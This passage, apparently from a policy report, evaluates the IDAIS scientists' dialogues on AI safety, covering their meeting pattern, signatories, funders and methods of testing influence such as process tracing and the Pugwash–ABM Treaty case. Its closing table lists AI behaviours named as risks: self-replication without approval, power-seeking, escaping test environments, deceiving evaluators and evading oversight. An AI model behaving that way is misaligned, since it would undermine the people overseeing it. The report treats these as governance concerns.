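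The gaps between meetings have grown. The first two averaged a little over five months and the last two nine and a half, whereas the Tajik group met about every two months. The American government changed hands between the Venice and Shanghai meetings, so the group did not meet during the winter of new appointments, when colleagues might have compared notes. If the next gap is like the last two, the sixth meeting will take place between about 10 January and early March 2027. A much later date would suggest that the series is slowing down, unless the organisers are waiting for a particular official meeting.

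Long gaps between meetings matter less if participants stay in touch, and some do. Four participants contributed to Singapore's exchange a month after the London meeting, but a government organised that exchange, so it is weak evidence about IDAIS. The IDAIS organisers could give an evaluator a count of the visits, joint papers and calls that began at their meetings, which would be a better measure of continuity than the time between meetings.

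Between 53 and 59 per cent of outside signatories signed again at the next meeting. Nobody has published a typical rate for scientist dialogues, so it is hard to say whether this is high or low, but it has stayed steady as the meetings have grown. The four lists contain 106 signatures from 58 people. Thirty people signed once, though 11 of them were newcomers in Shanghai, and no later list has been published. Six signed all four: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. According to Tsinghua University, Bengio, Yao and Russell also signed in London.

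Neither of the two serving officials signed again, which limits the access to government that returning participants can provide. None of the four Chinese business people who signed in Beijing signed in Venice. The AI company Zhipu was still represented in Venice, but by its chief scientist instead of its chief executive, so an evaluator should count returning institutions as well as returning people.

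The Chinese side has changed more than the Western one. Of the 11 Venice signatories who work in China, only five signed in Shanghai, although the trip was far shorter for them. Of the 15 outside signatories who work elsewhere, nine did. Three people from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed in Beijing and two in Venice, but none signed in Shanghai, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner. The local partner may have influenced the guest list. IDAIS seems to have lost some of its regulars in Beijing, where the ministries are, while gaining new people in Shanghai.

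Signatures are an imperfect record of attendance. The organisers report that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended in Shanghai and that Ya-Qin Zhang attended in Venice, but neither is listed as a signatory for the meeting he attended. An evaluator should ask for the attendance lists, in confidence if necessary.

Full retention would not be a good sign either. If the same people sign every time, the group may have stopped recruiting, and its members may agree because they no longer hear anything new. The share of newcomers fell from 54 per cent in Beijing to 34 per cent in Shanghai. That is still plenty, but another fall of the same size would be worth asking about.

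### The money on record

The Safe AI Forum's known funding comes from three American grant-makers. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation uses money from a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has funded work on extinction risks for years.

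| Funder | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 | Two grants, given as one total | The forum's work on AI policy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $500,000, reported | 2024 | Unspecified |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025, 12 months | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026, 12 months | Core support for IDAIS |

The figures for Open Philanthropy and the Packard Foundation come from the funders' own pages. Packard's is titled *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the forum's formal name. The $500,000 from Tallinn's fund is a second-hand report and needs checking with the fund. If it is right, the known total is about $2.1 million, of which Open Philanthropy provided 55 per cent, and Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund together provided 79 per cent.

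This is a lot of money for unofficial diplomacy. Open Philanthropy's two grants to a single organisation nearly equal the Princeton students' low estimate of what ten American funders spent on Track II in a year, although prices have risen since. Packard's grants are smaller and last a year each, so one grant covers about one meeting at the current pace. The second was half the size of the first, but Packard also moved it from "special initiatives" to a programme on democracy, rights and governance, which may mean the foundation now sees the dialogues as part of its regular work. It is hard to conclude much from either change without knowing the foundation's reasons.

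The record doesn't show what a meeting costs, how the forum divides its money between IDAIS and its other projects, or how many months it could continue if its largest funder left. The forum's annual tax return, which American law requires it to make public, should at least give its total income and spending, but need not name donors.

The early money is also hard to trace. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) describes the forum as a "fiscally sponsored" project from 2023, meaning that FAR.AI, an established charity, held its funds until it could act as a charity itself. Donors who paid for the meetings at Ditchley Park and in Beijing may therefore appear in FAR.AI's accounts. FAR.AI announced in May 2025 that it had finished handing over the forum's activities, but the two organisations are still close. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity.

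Partners also contribute in ways that leave no grant record. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, hosted the Venice meeting in its own building. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which receives Chinese government money, was a partner in 2025. If it paid for rooms or meals, Chinese public funds have already supported an IDAIS meeting. The organisers haven't published who paid for what.

### Funders who already agree

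*International Dialogues on AI Safety* states that the Safe AI Forum takes no funding from corporate AI laboratories. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, since the statements ask governments to regulate those companies. But Moskovitz and Tallinn, the two largest known sources of money, both invested in Anthropic in 2021, so they have had a stake in a company that the proposed rules would affect. Those rules would also cost Anthropic money, and there is no sign that either man has tried to shape the statements, but an evaluator should disclose the connection before a critic raises it.

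Shared belief is probably a bigger influence than investments, because a funder who agrees with the organisers has no need to tell them what to discuss. Open Philanthropy made its grants to the forum under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 public appeal for an international agreement. The call's *Individual Signatories* also lists three people who have signed IDAIS statements, Gleave, Tang Jie of Zhipu, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

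The agenda would still be different with other donors. Governments told the United Nations that their priority was help with building AI capacity, and none of the five IDAIS statements is mainly about that, or about jobs or surveillance. Officials from poorer countries could fairly say that the dialogue addresses the worries of rich donors, although extreme risks are a reasonable subject for a small group of scientists and one that governments may neglect. An evaluator can test the organisers' freedom by asking whether they have ever changed a topic at an official's request. The turn to cyberattacks in London, in the month of the Mythos release, is a possible example if the organisers can show that an official suggested it.

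The same agreement affects the guest list. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of AI taking control are badly mistaken. LeCun isn't on any of the four lists. He may have declined an invitation, or the organisers may not have sent one because his presence would have made a joint statement impossible. Either way, officials who share his doubts can dismiss the statements as the opinion of people who already agreed. Inviting a few serious critics and letting them publish a dissent would make the others' agreement more persuasive, though the statements would probably become vaguer.

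Funding sources have hurt credibility in Washington before. In October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, and critics complained that a billionaire was buying influence for his own view of the risks. An American official who remembers the story may discount anything the same donor funds. Officials in Beijing could suspect that Americans are paying Chinese scientists to support limits on China's progress.

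Funding from several countries would make both suspicions harder to sustain. Allen and colleagues similarly wanted the United States to match other donors' funds for talks in the Middle East, so that it didn't appear to dominate them. IDAIS could publish a list of contributions by country, including those in kind. If Chinese, American and European institutions each paid a visible share, it would be hard to call the dialogue a foreign project.

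Short grants also encourage organisers to claim results too early. A forum that reapplies every 12 months needs results to show each year, but a new law takes several years. Organisers therefore have reason to promise too much, as some in Carstarphen and Shapiro's study did, and to quote an enthusiastic official. The programme officer who chose the grant wants it to have worked too. Evaluators may have a similar conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy also gave $2.5 million to GovAI, a research group on AI governance, and $358,850 to the Forecasting Research Institute, so an evaluator from either would share a funder with the forum. Donors can reduce some of this bias through the terms they set for evaluation.

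A donor who sincerely fears a catastrophe has a strong reason to find out whether talks reduce the danger. If they don't, the money could go to something else, such as technical research. Companies and governments that pay for dialogues often have less reason to care about the answer.

### Whether governments would have paid

The organisers' best defence is that nobody else would have funded these talks, and the case is strong for the United States. The head of the US delegation at Delhi rejected global governance of AI, and in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, the United States joined the UN's dialogue only at working level. The US Institute of Peace, the public body most likely to have paid, had lost nearly all its staff when the Trump administration took it over in March 2025. Private donors kept IDAIS going through its Shanghai and London meetings while the two governments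 held no official dialogue on AI.

American reluctance to fund unofficial talks predates this administration. In 2013 Allen and colleagues found that the government's aid agency generally declined to fund conflict resolution projects in Israel and the West Bank, citing perceived concerns in Congress about supporting specific negotiating proposals. IDAIS publishes specific proposals after every meeting. Allen and colleagues also describe European governments that paid small organisations for a broad mission and let them arrange sensitive contacts on their own initiative. So some governments will fund unofficial talks if they can keep their distance from the content.

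Governments have also paid for scientists to work together on AI. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, according to am730's *2026 年《國際人工智能安全報告》勾勒快速變革與新興風險* (2026). Singapore organised the exchanges behind its consensus texts. Either government might have paid for something like IDAIS if asked, but neither process was set up to tell governments what to ban. A government that funded a joint demand to ban certain AI systems would have had to answer for it, and would probably have asked the scientists to soften it.

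The defensible claim is that private money paid for scientists to write prescriptive texts together and take them to Chinese officials, at a time when Washington would not have paid for this and no one has shown that any other government would have. The scientists might still have met without that money, since many already knew each other and some also met through the British and Singaporean processes or other unofficial dialogues. An evaluator should credit the donors with the additional meetings and texts, and ask the organisers whether they ever approached a government for money and what it answered. A written refusal would support the organisers' case far better than the assumption that governments would have said no.

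## How to test whether talks changed a policy

A dialogue can have good timing, well-connected guests and secure funding and still have no effect on policy. To show that it influenced a particular policy, an evaluator has to connect what scientists said in private to what officials later wrote, and then weigh what else could have led the officials to write it.

Organisers who say that their talks influenced a policy may be claiming either attribution or contribution. *Attribution* is the claim that the policy would not have taken the form it did, or come when it did, without the talks. *Contribution* is the weaker claim that the talks were one of several causes.

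A hypothetical case shows how contribution differs from attribution. Physicists from two rival countries meet to discuss weapons that destroy satellites. Their joint statement asks governments to renounce any test that leaves wreckage in orbit, and calls this the "clean orbit" rule. Eleven months later, one of the two governments promises in a new space policy to follow a "clean orbit" rule. If the officials who drafted the policy took the idea from the physicists, the dialogue contributed, even if a collision in space had already convinced the minister that action was needed. To claim attribution, the organisers would have to show that without the physicists the government would have promised something different, or made the promise later.

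A claim that a dialogue contributed to a policy is easier to prove, but it is also easier to abuse, because almost anything that came before the policy can be presented as one of its causes. An organiser who makes this claim should say which step the dialogue affected, such as the wording of the draft or the decision to publish that year.

### Why experiments and statistics help little

Medical researchers test a drug by giving it to some randomly chosen patients and not to others. Nobody can randomly choose which hostile governments will have scientists talking in the background. Scacco and Warren could run their experiment on religious groups because they were studying the behavior of many individuals, whereas an evaluator trying to explain a treaty has only one case.

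Researchers can compare past cases statistically, but the conditions that make talks possible also make agreement more likely. When relations are improving, governments let their scientists travel and also sign more agreements. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of rival countries, 50 have improving relations. Scientists hold talks in 40 of those 50 pairs and in 10 of the other 50. Half of the improving pairs reach an agreement, as do a tenth of the others, whether or not their scientists held talks. That gives agreements in 21 of the 50 pairs with talks and 9 of the 50 without. Talks would seem to more than double the chance of agreement, although they have no effect in this example.

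A researcher could correct for this by measuring how far relations had improved before the talks began. But that depends largely on what leaders privately wanted, which historians often learn only decades later.

### Contribution analysis

Evaluators of development programmes often have no comparison group either. Around 2000 the Canadian evaluator John Mayne proposed contribution analysis as a way to reach a reasonable conclusion without one. The evaluator writes down how the programme should produce its result, collects the existing evidence for each step, and writes a short account of what the programme contributed. They then collect more evidence on the points a sceptic would attack and revise the account.

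Contribution analysis makes people spell out their assumptions, but it gives little help in deciding how much each piece of evidence is worth. An evaluator can easily collect documents that fit the organisers' account without noticing that they fit other accounts equally well. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne therefore combined the method with process tracing, which has explicit rules for weighing evidence. They tried this on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school, and claimed only to increase confidence that the programme had an impact, not to measure it.

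Contribution tracing, a related method, is closer to unofficial diplomacy. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* gives the example of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Campaigners, like the organisers of a dialogue, want a government to change its position, and they have the same reasons to overstate their part when it does.

### The causal chain and its rivals

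Process tracing tests a causal claim in a single case by checking each step for evidence that rival explanations would not predict. Political scientists have used it for decades to explain events such as wars and treaties. Raimondo explains in *Process Tracing* that its users ask how and why something worked and don't try to calculate how much effect it had.

The evaluator first writes out the causal chain, stating who told what to whom, when, and what that person did next. The theory of change in a grant proposal is usually too vague for this. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British charity that studies access to higher education, recommends enough detail to produce hypotheses that evidence could contradict. For the clean orbit rule, the chain might run as follows.

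1. In March the physicists agree on the phrase.
2. In April one of them briefs the head of the treaty office in the space ministry.
3. In June her staff use the phrase in a first draft.
4. In November the defence ministry reviews the draft and leaves the phrase in.
5. In February the minister publishes the policy.

Each step between the talks and the policy change should leave a trace, such as an entry in the official's diary, a dated draft or the defence ministry's comments. If the evaluator can't think of any trace a step would leave, nobody can test that step, and the evaluator should say so in the report.

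The next step is to list rival explanations. A working paper at the United Nations may have used the phrase first. The collision in space may have prompted the rule by itself. The other government may have proposed it through its embassy, or a satellite company may have lobbied for it. An official may even have suggested the phrase to a physicist before the meeting so that scientists would recommend what the ministry already wanted. An evaluator who spends three months on the organisers' explanation and an afternoon on the others will almost certainly conclude that the organisers were right.

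Some rival explanations can be true together. For example, a collision might have made the minister act while the physicists supplied the wording. The evaluator can therefore compare "the dialogue played a part" with "the dialogue played no part", counting any combination that includes the dialogue under the first.

A timeline helps keep track of all this, but it has to begin well before the dialogue. One that starts on the opening day makes the dialogue look like the origin of everything on it.

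The evaluator then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Evidence supports the claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true. Participants usually remember a meeting as important whether or not it influenced policy, so their memories are weak evidence. Even a mundane fact is much stronger evidence if every rival explanation makes it unlikely.

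### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence by how passing or failing a test affects a hypothesis. Failing a *hoop test* eliminates a hypothesis, but passing does not prove it. The simplest hoop test checks timing, since a cause has to come before its effect (BetterEvaluation). If the treaty office was already using "clean orbit" in January, the March meeting did not supply the phrase. If it wasn't, the meeting remains a possible source, along with everything else that happened after January.

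Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports the hypothesis, but failing it weakens the hypothesis only slightly. For example, finding an email in which the head of the treaty office tells her staff to copy a sentence from the physicists' statement would pass the test. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against copying, because most offices that copied a sentence would have no such email or would not release it.

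Collier also describes the *straw in the wind*, which slightly favours one explanation without settling the question, although several together can make a stronger case. His remaining category, the *doubly decisive* test, confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, but a hoop test and a smoking-gun test together sometimes come close.

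Collier teaches the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone kills a racehorse trainer with a savage blow to the head. One suspect, Simpson, is timid. If a timid man could never strike such a blow, Simpson fails a hoop test and is ruled out. If a timid man is only unlikely to strike it, Simpson's timidity is a straw in the wind and he remains a suspect. The category depends partly on what the investigator assumes about people, so two careful evaluators may classify the same document differently. It helps if they put numbers on their assumptions.

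### The example in numbers

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30 per cent estimate that the dialogue influenced the space policy, perhaps because about a third of similar claims have held up. The published policy then contains the phrase "clean orbit". The evaluator judges that the phrase had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the dialogue had influence and a 30 per cent chance if it had none, since other people were using similar words. These two figures don't have to add up to 100 because they describe different situations.

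The probability that the talks had influence and the phrase appears is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The probability that they had no influence and the phrase appears anyway is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Since the phrase did appear, the probability of influence is now 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.21), or about 46 per cent. It is still slightly more likely than not that the talks had no influence, although many organisers would announce success at this point.

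The evaluator next asks the ministry for its files and looks for an official record that credits the dialogue. Officials seldom write down where they found an idea, so such a record would turn up only 20 per cent of the time even if the dialogue had influenced the policy, and perhaps 1 per cent of the time if it had not.

| Evidence | Chance if there was influence | Chance if there was none | Belief afterwards |
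|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 30% |
| Official text repeats the phrase | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Then a record credits the dialogue | 20% | 1% | 94% |
| Or no such record turns up | 80% | 99% | 41% |

The record is smoking-gun evidence that the talks changed the policy. Finding it raises belief that they did from 46 per cent to about 94, while not finding it lowers belief only to about 41. The search can do little harm to the organisers' case, so they should always agree to it.

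A hoop test produces the opposite pattern. The evaluator could ask for drafts written before the meeting instead of asking for a credit. If the dialogue supplied the phrase, the chance of finding it in an earlier draft is perhaps 2 per cent, allowing for a misdated file. If the phrase came from elsewhere, the chance might be 30 per cent. Finding it would lower the probability that the dialogue supplied the phrase from 46 per cent to about 5, and not finding it would raise that probability only to about 55.

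All these inputs are guesses, so the evaluator should vary them. Someone who started at 10 per cent would reach 18 per cent after the phrase and 82 per cent after the record, while someone who started at 50 per cent would reach 67 and then 98 per cent. Strong evidence brings their estimates closer together.

The result depends most on the 1 per cent chance that a credit would appear without any influence. Suppose officials in this ministry often thank visiting scientists out of courtesy, so that this chance is 10 per cent. Finding a credit would then raise belief in influence from 46 per cent to 63 per cent, rather than 94. The completeness of the files also matters, because a missing document counts against a claim only to the extent that the document should have been there. If the archives were open and well enough kept that real influence would leave a credit 80 per cent of the time, an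 empty search would cut belief from 46 per cent to about 15.

Evaluators often make two mistakes with this arithmetic. The first is counting the same evidence twice, such as when three newspapers report one press release or ten participants heard the same story from the organiser. After the first few interviews, a different kind of source will usually add more than another interview. The second is treating a high probability as proof that the talks changed the policy. Even if evaluators are 94 per cent confident that the physicists supplied the wording, the ministry might have made the same promise in other words.

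### Pugwash and the missile defence treaty

The best-known claim that scientists' talks changed a major policy concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. *What is Pugwash?*, by the Pugwash movement's organisation for students and young professionals (ISYP), calls the early Pugwash Conferences "formative" in the development of this treaty and four others.

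An anti-ballistic missile shoots down an incoming nuclear missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two places each, the capital and one field of long-range missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev reduced the limit to one site each in 1974, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow, and Congress soon closed the American one in North Dakota. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

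The case for banning missile defences was counterintuitive and took some explaining, even to physicists. American scientists argued that these defences were bad for *strategic stability* in two ways. If one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more, since extra warheads were the cheapest way to overwhelm the defence. The defences would also make a crisis more dangerous. A modest system could not stop a full attack, but it might stop the ragged retaliation of a country that had already lost most of its missiles, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

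Soviet officials initially disliked the idea of limiting defences. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, sums up their view as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". Within a few years they agreed to give up almost all of their defences, and historians want to know why.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, makes the fullest case that the scientists influenced policy. His book *Unarmed forces* (1999) has one chapter on missile defence under Nikita Khrushchev and another on Brezhnev and the treaty. In his account, American scientists came to believe that the defences were destabilising, and they persuaded influential Soviet scientists at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. Those scientists passed the argument to Soviet leaders, who then agreed to limits.

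Historians don't dispute the first link, and the evidence for the second is good. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. After further informal talks, he was more sympathetic by the end of the year, and two Americans who had met him before and after credited the talks. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, also thinks the large conferences were not enough and the scientists needed smaller, more effective forms of contact. The most important was a US–Soviet study group on arms control, first proposed at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975.

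The evidence for the third link is thin. The Soviet participants had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev, the prime minister and the commission that dealt with arms control. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits at a Pugwash conference while a military official in his own delegation argued against them, and the dispute attracted the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. Evangelista also argues that a participant who worked for the KGB could have reported directly to the leadership. This evidence passes a hoop test, since it shows that the leaders could have heard the argument from the scientists. But researchers have found hardly any record of a scientist putting the case to a leader.

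For the fourth link, Evangelista relies partly on what Soviet officials said afterwards. They began to defend limits by appealing to strategic stability, both in public and in private conversations with Americans, and he infers that someone must have taught them the argument. This is weak, "straw in the wind" evidence, because negotiators who want a deal often adopt the other side's vocabulary. In the later START talks on cutting long-range nuclear weapons, both governments appealed to strategic stability but meant different things by it. Cameron (2025) concludes in *Negotiating Primacy* that the 1991 START treaty did not reconcile the two meanings and that Washington's prevailed. If the Soviets could use the phrase in 1991 without accepting the American idea, they could have done the same twenty years earlier.

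One Soviet memorandum looks like conclusive evidence that talks between scientists influenced a treaty. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023), a set of lecture slides, quotes the memorandum, which is dated 24 September 1972, four months after Brezhnev and Nixon signed the ABM Treaty. In it, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who led the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote that governments had taken up several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties, including the ABM Treaty.

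However, Millionshchikov had a stake in the claim. He was drafting a report to the leadership of the Academy of Sciences on fifteen years of the movement he helped to run, and he credited it with six agreements. He would probably have credited Pugwash with the treaty whether or not it deserved the credit. If the chance of his doing so was 90 per cent when Pugwash deserved the credit and 80 per cent when it didn't, the memorandum should raise a reader's confidence that it did only from 50 per cent to about 53. An equivalent note by a Soviet negotiator with no connection to Pugwash would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has produced one.

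In the Physics Today article *Arms Control Physics*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel credits Millionshchikov and another Soviet physicist, Lev Artsimovich, with helping to change their government's mind. His testimony has the same problem, because he belonged to the community of scientists whose influence he was describing.

### Six claims and six verdicts

The topic page *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists a September 2022 reassessment of the case. The reassessment divides the general argument for unofficial talks into six claims and examines how far the treaty supports each.

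| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talks produce new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans arrived with the argument already made |
| Talks change what participants want | Strong positive evidence | The head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind, and others probably did |
| They would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak positive evidence | There were few other places to meet, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and thinking |
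| Participants carry ideas to governments and so change policy | Weak positive evidence | Access was good, but records of its use are scarce |
| Talks share information and build relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | The scientists came to trust each other, but governments did not use the conferences to explain their plans |
| Talks lead to solutions that suit both sides | Weak positive evidence | The treaty improved relations but probably did little to slow the arms race |

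Both strong verdicts are on claims about the scientists, and every claim that extends to government policy gets a weak one. Reviews of other dialogues found much the same pattern, and half a century of research on the most famous case has not changed it.

The third verdict depends on how else the argument could have reached Soviet scientists. When the conferences began in 1957, American and Soviet scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss nuclear policy with each other. A Soviet physicist could read American journals, but their contributors wrote about American interests and had no reason to explain why limits would suit Moscow. At Pugwash he could question them in person, several times if necessary. But Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Soviet leadership in July 1967 urging it to accept an American proposal for limits, so at least one eminent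 physicist had reached the same conclusion without attending the conferences.

The author still called the treaty a big win for unofficial talks, which is generous because two of the most important steps received weak verdicts. In a later exchange with readers, the author narrowed the claim, saying that Pugwash was probably necessary for the Soviet negotiators to want and propose broad limits, but not for the treaty itself, because hard bargaining might have led Moscow to accept an American proposal anyway. The author also chose the case because it was a likely success, so it can show how much unofficial talks might achieve at their best, but not what a typical dialogue achieves.

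### Whether Soviet leaders already doubted the technology

The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet leaders no longer expected missile defence to work. Khrushchev had boasted in 1962 that his rockets could hit a fly in outer space, but by the time his successors negotiated the treaty, Soviet projects had gone badly and some official assessments were pessimistic. If the leaders thought the defences were useless, they would have lost almost nothing by giving them up, and they would have gained a first arms control agreement with the United States. In that case, they would have signed even without knowing about the idea of strategic stability.

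Evangelista thinks that significant optimism about the technology remained, which is the main point of disagreement. A leader who still hoped for a working shield would need a strong reason to renounce it. The wish for a diplomatic success doesn't seem strong enough, but the scientists' argument could have been. The 2022 author considered the two possibilities about equally likely. On that view, the chance that the scientists made the difference is at best around one in two, since Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument from someone else.

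The right document could settle much of this. Minutes showing that the Soviet leadership had decided before the negotiations that the Moscow system was a waste of money would come close to proving the rival explanation. A confident forecast for the system from the defence ministry in 1970, with evidence that Brezhnev believed it, would seriously weaken that explanation. The available evidence on what the leaders believed is unclear.

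The rival explanation, doubts about the technology, is also not fully separate from Pugwash. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, a group of Soviet scientists wrote in the 1980s to American colleagues who had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile as well as counterproductive. If that is right, some of the doubts about the technology may have come from the same conversations as the argument about stability. Doubts that came from failed Soviet tests would be evidence against the scientists' influence, while doubts that came from American physicists would be evidence for it. The letter is not neutral evidence, though, because the Soviet scientists were worried about President Reagan's plans for a new missile defence and wanted to know where the Americans stood.

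**The official channel** is another possible explanation for a policy change. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, director of the American arms control agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster suggested that both countries could renounce large missile defences, which he said would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Nazarkin, who quotes Dobrynin's memoirs, traces the later negotiations back to consultations that began that year, and writes that the American reasoning eventually reached Soviet leaders. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was still rejecting the argument at Pugwash. So the argument arrived through both Pugwash and the official channel at about the same time, and an evaluator can't tell from the order of events which one mattered.

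American officials repeated the point for years, including during the negotiations. The scientists had an advantage because Soviet colleagues had reason to think they were sincere, whereas an American official might have been trying to trick Moscow into disarming. That is a plausible argument about what should have happened, but no Soviet leader is on record as distinguishing between the scientists and the officials in this way.

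Evangelista also gives other reasons for Soviet restraint. The two arsenals had become roughly equal, so a freeze would not leave either side behind. The arms race was expensive, and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and feared another. Nixon and Kissinger believed that the American missile defence programme gave Moscow a reason to bargain. These explanations don't rule out a contribution by the scientists, but together they make it harder to believe that the treaty depended on it.

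### How other historians see the treaty

Kubbig goes further than Evangelista. He argues that Pugwash and the study group radically changed the Soviet leadership's position, and that the Soviet Union adopted an approach to arms control that had been quite foreign to it. He attributes the success to the scientists raising an important subject at the right moment, building lasting networks, and looking for interests the two sides shared. But he too studied a success, and other dialogues may have done all three and achieved nothing.

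Emanuel Adler gave a different account, in which American experts worked out the theory of arms control at home and their own government adopted it as the basis for negotiations before it spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista said in 1994 that Adler's 1992 article on the group around Doty had partly beaten him to the subject, according to Spencer's notes in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Evangelista's slides hint at how the American government might have adopted the theory. Around 1960, Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser, took part in an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT, with Doty among the scientists. If officials from that seminar later put its ideas to Moscow, scientists influenced the treaty, but the decisive conversations took place among Americans in Massachusetts. An evaluator who counted every effect of scientists on policy as an effect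 of dialogue would credit Pugwash with that influence too.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty managed to advance disarmament, stability and national advantage together. People who wanted different things could all vote for the same text, which may be why no single explanation of the treaty has been accepted. If this is right, historians may never find one main reason for the treaty, and any one group of supporters can fairly claim only to have contributed to it.

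### What took decades to learn

An investigator could have established some of this in 1972. Attendance lists existed, and the Americans who had argued with the Soviet delegation were alive and willing to talk. The investigator could have checked the 1964 change of mind without an archive, by asking two people what their colleague had thought that January and what he thought in December. Anyone who waited had to rely on memories that the treaty's success had probably biased in the talks' favor.

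The evidence about governments took much longer to emerge. Evangelista published his book 27 years after the treaty, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and its archives had partly opened. Spencer's notes from 1994 record him saying that the archives held less than one might hope. The American side of the negotiations is now well documented, thanks partly to papers that the National Security Archive has collected and published, but the Soviet side is not. Researchers therefore know far more about what the Americans offered than about what Brezhnev's advisers told him.

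While the relevant Soviet files stay closed or missing, the scientists' absence from the available records should reduce belief in the Pugwash claim very little, as in the invented search that lowered belief from 46 per cent to 41. If historians one day read the full minutes and find no mention of the scientists, belief should fall much further.

Soviet and American scientists had so few ways to meet that a historian of Pugwash could list most of them. Evangelista points out that Chinese and American contacts are much more extensive, so a meeting of arms control scientists is no longer so special. An idea that reaches Beijing today could have travelled through hundreds of conferences, joint papers and former students, and an evaluator would have to consider far more rival explanations than Evangelista did.

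## Testing the claims made for AI dialogues

The claims made for the AI dialogues are at most three years old, and the files that would settle them are closed. An evaluator can still sort the claims into four groups. A claim is *shown* when every step has evidence and no rival explanation would predict that evidence. It is *plausible* when every step could have happened and some evidence supports it, but a rival explanation fits that evidence about as well. It is *unsupported* when a step it depends on has no evidence, and *contradicted* when evidence shows that a step did not happen.

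Three claims are specific enough to test: that the Beijing red lines of March 2024 entered official policy, that a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University prepared the Geneva talks of May 2024, and that the Venice statement led to the US–China channel for AI incidents.

### The red lines and the Seoul summit

The case that the red lines influenced policy starts with similar wording. On 11 March 2024 the scientists in Beijing said AI systems should not copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), agreed by ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, included among severe risks "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The UK government's *New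 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes Seoul as the first time countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for the most advanced models.

Some people could also have carried the words from one meeting to the other. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, and British officials may have attended the Beijing meeting. Kwok-Yan Lam, who ran a Singapore government-backed research centre, signed the red lines, and Singapore's minister joined the Seoul statement. Yoshua Bengio also signed them and chaired the interim scientific report that the ministers named.

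The claim is true only if somebody drafting the Seoul statement had the Beijing text and changed the draft because of it, and the other delegations left the change in. The table compares the scientists' list with the ministers' statement and with China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the Chinese text most often compared with the red lines.

| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | China's framework, 2024–2026 |
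|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval | A severe risk, in nearly the same words | Self-copying in version 1.0, self-improvement in 3.0 |
| Seeking power | Only the broader risk of evading human oversight | Power-seeking in 1.0, escape from test environments in 3.0 |
| Helping to make weapons of mass destruction | Chemical and biological weapons, for non-state actors | A listed misuse |
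| Cyberattacks | Not among the severe risks | A listed misuse |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | A way of evading oversight | Models that deceive evaluators, in 3.0 |
| Force: "No AI system should" | Ministers recognise the risks and plan to set thresholds | Guidance |

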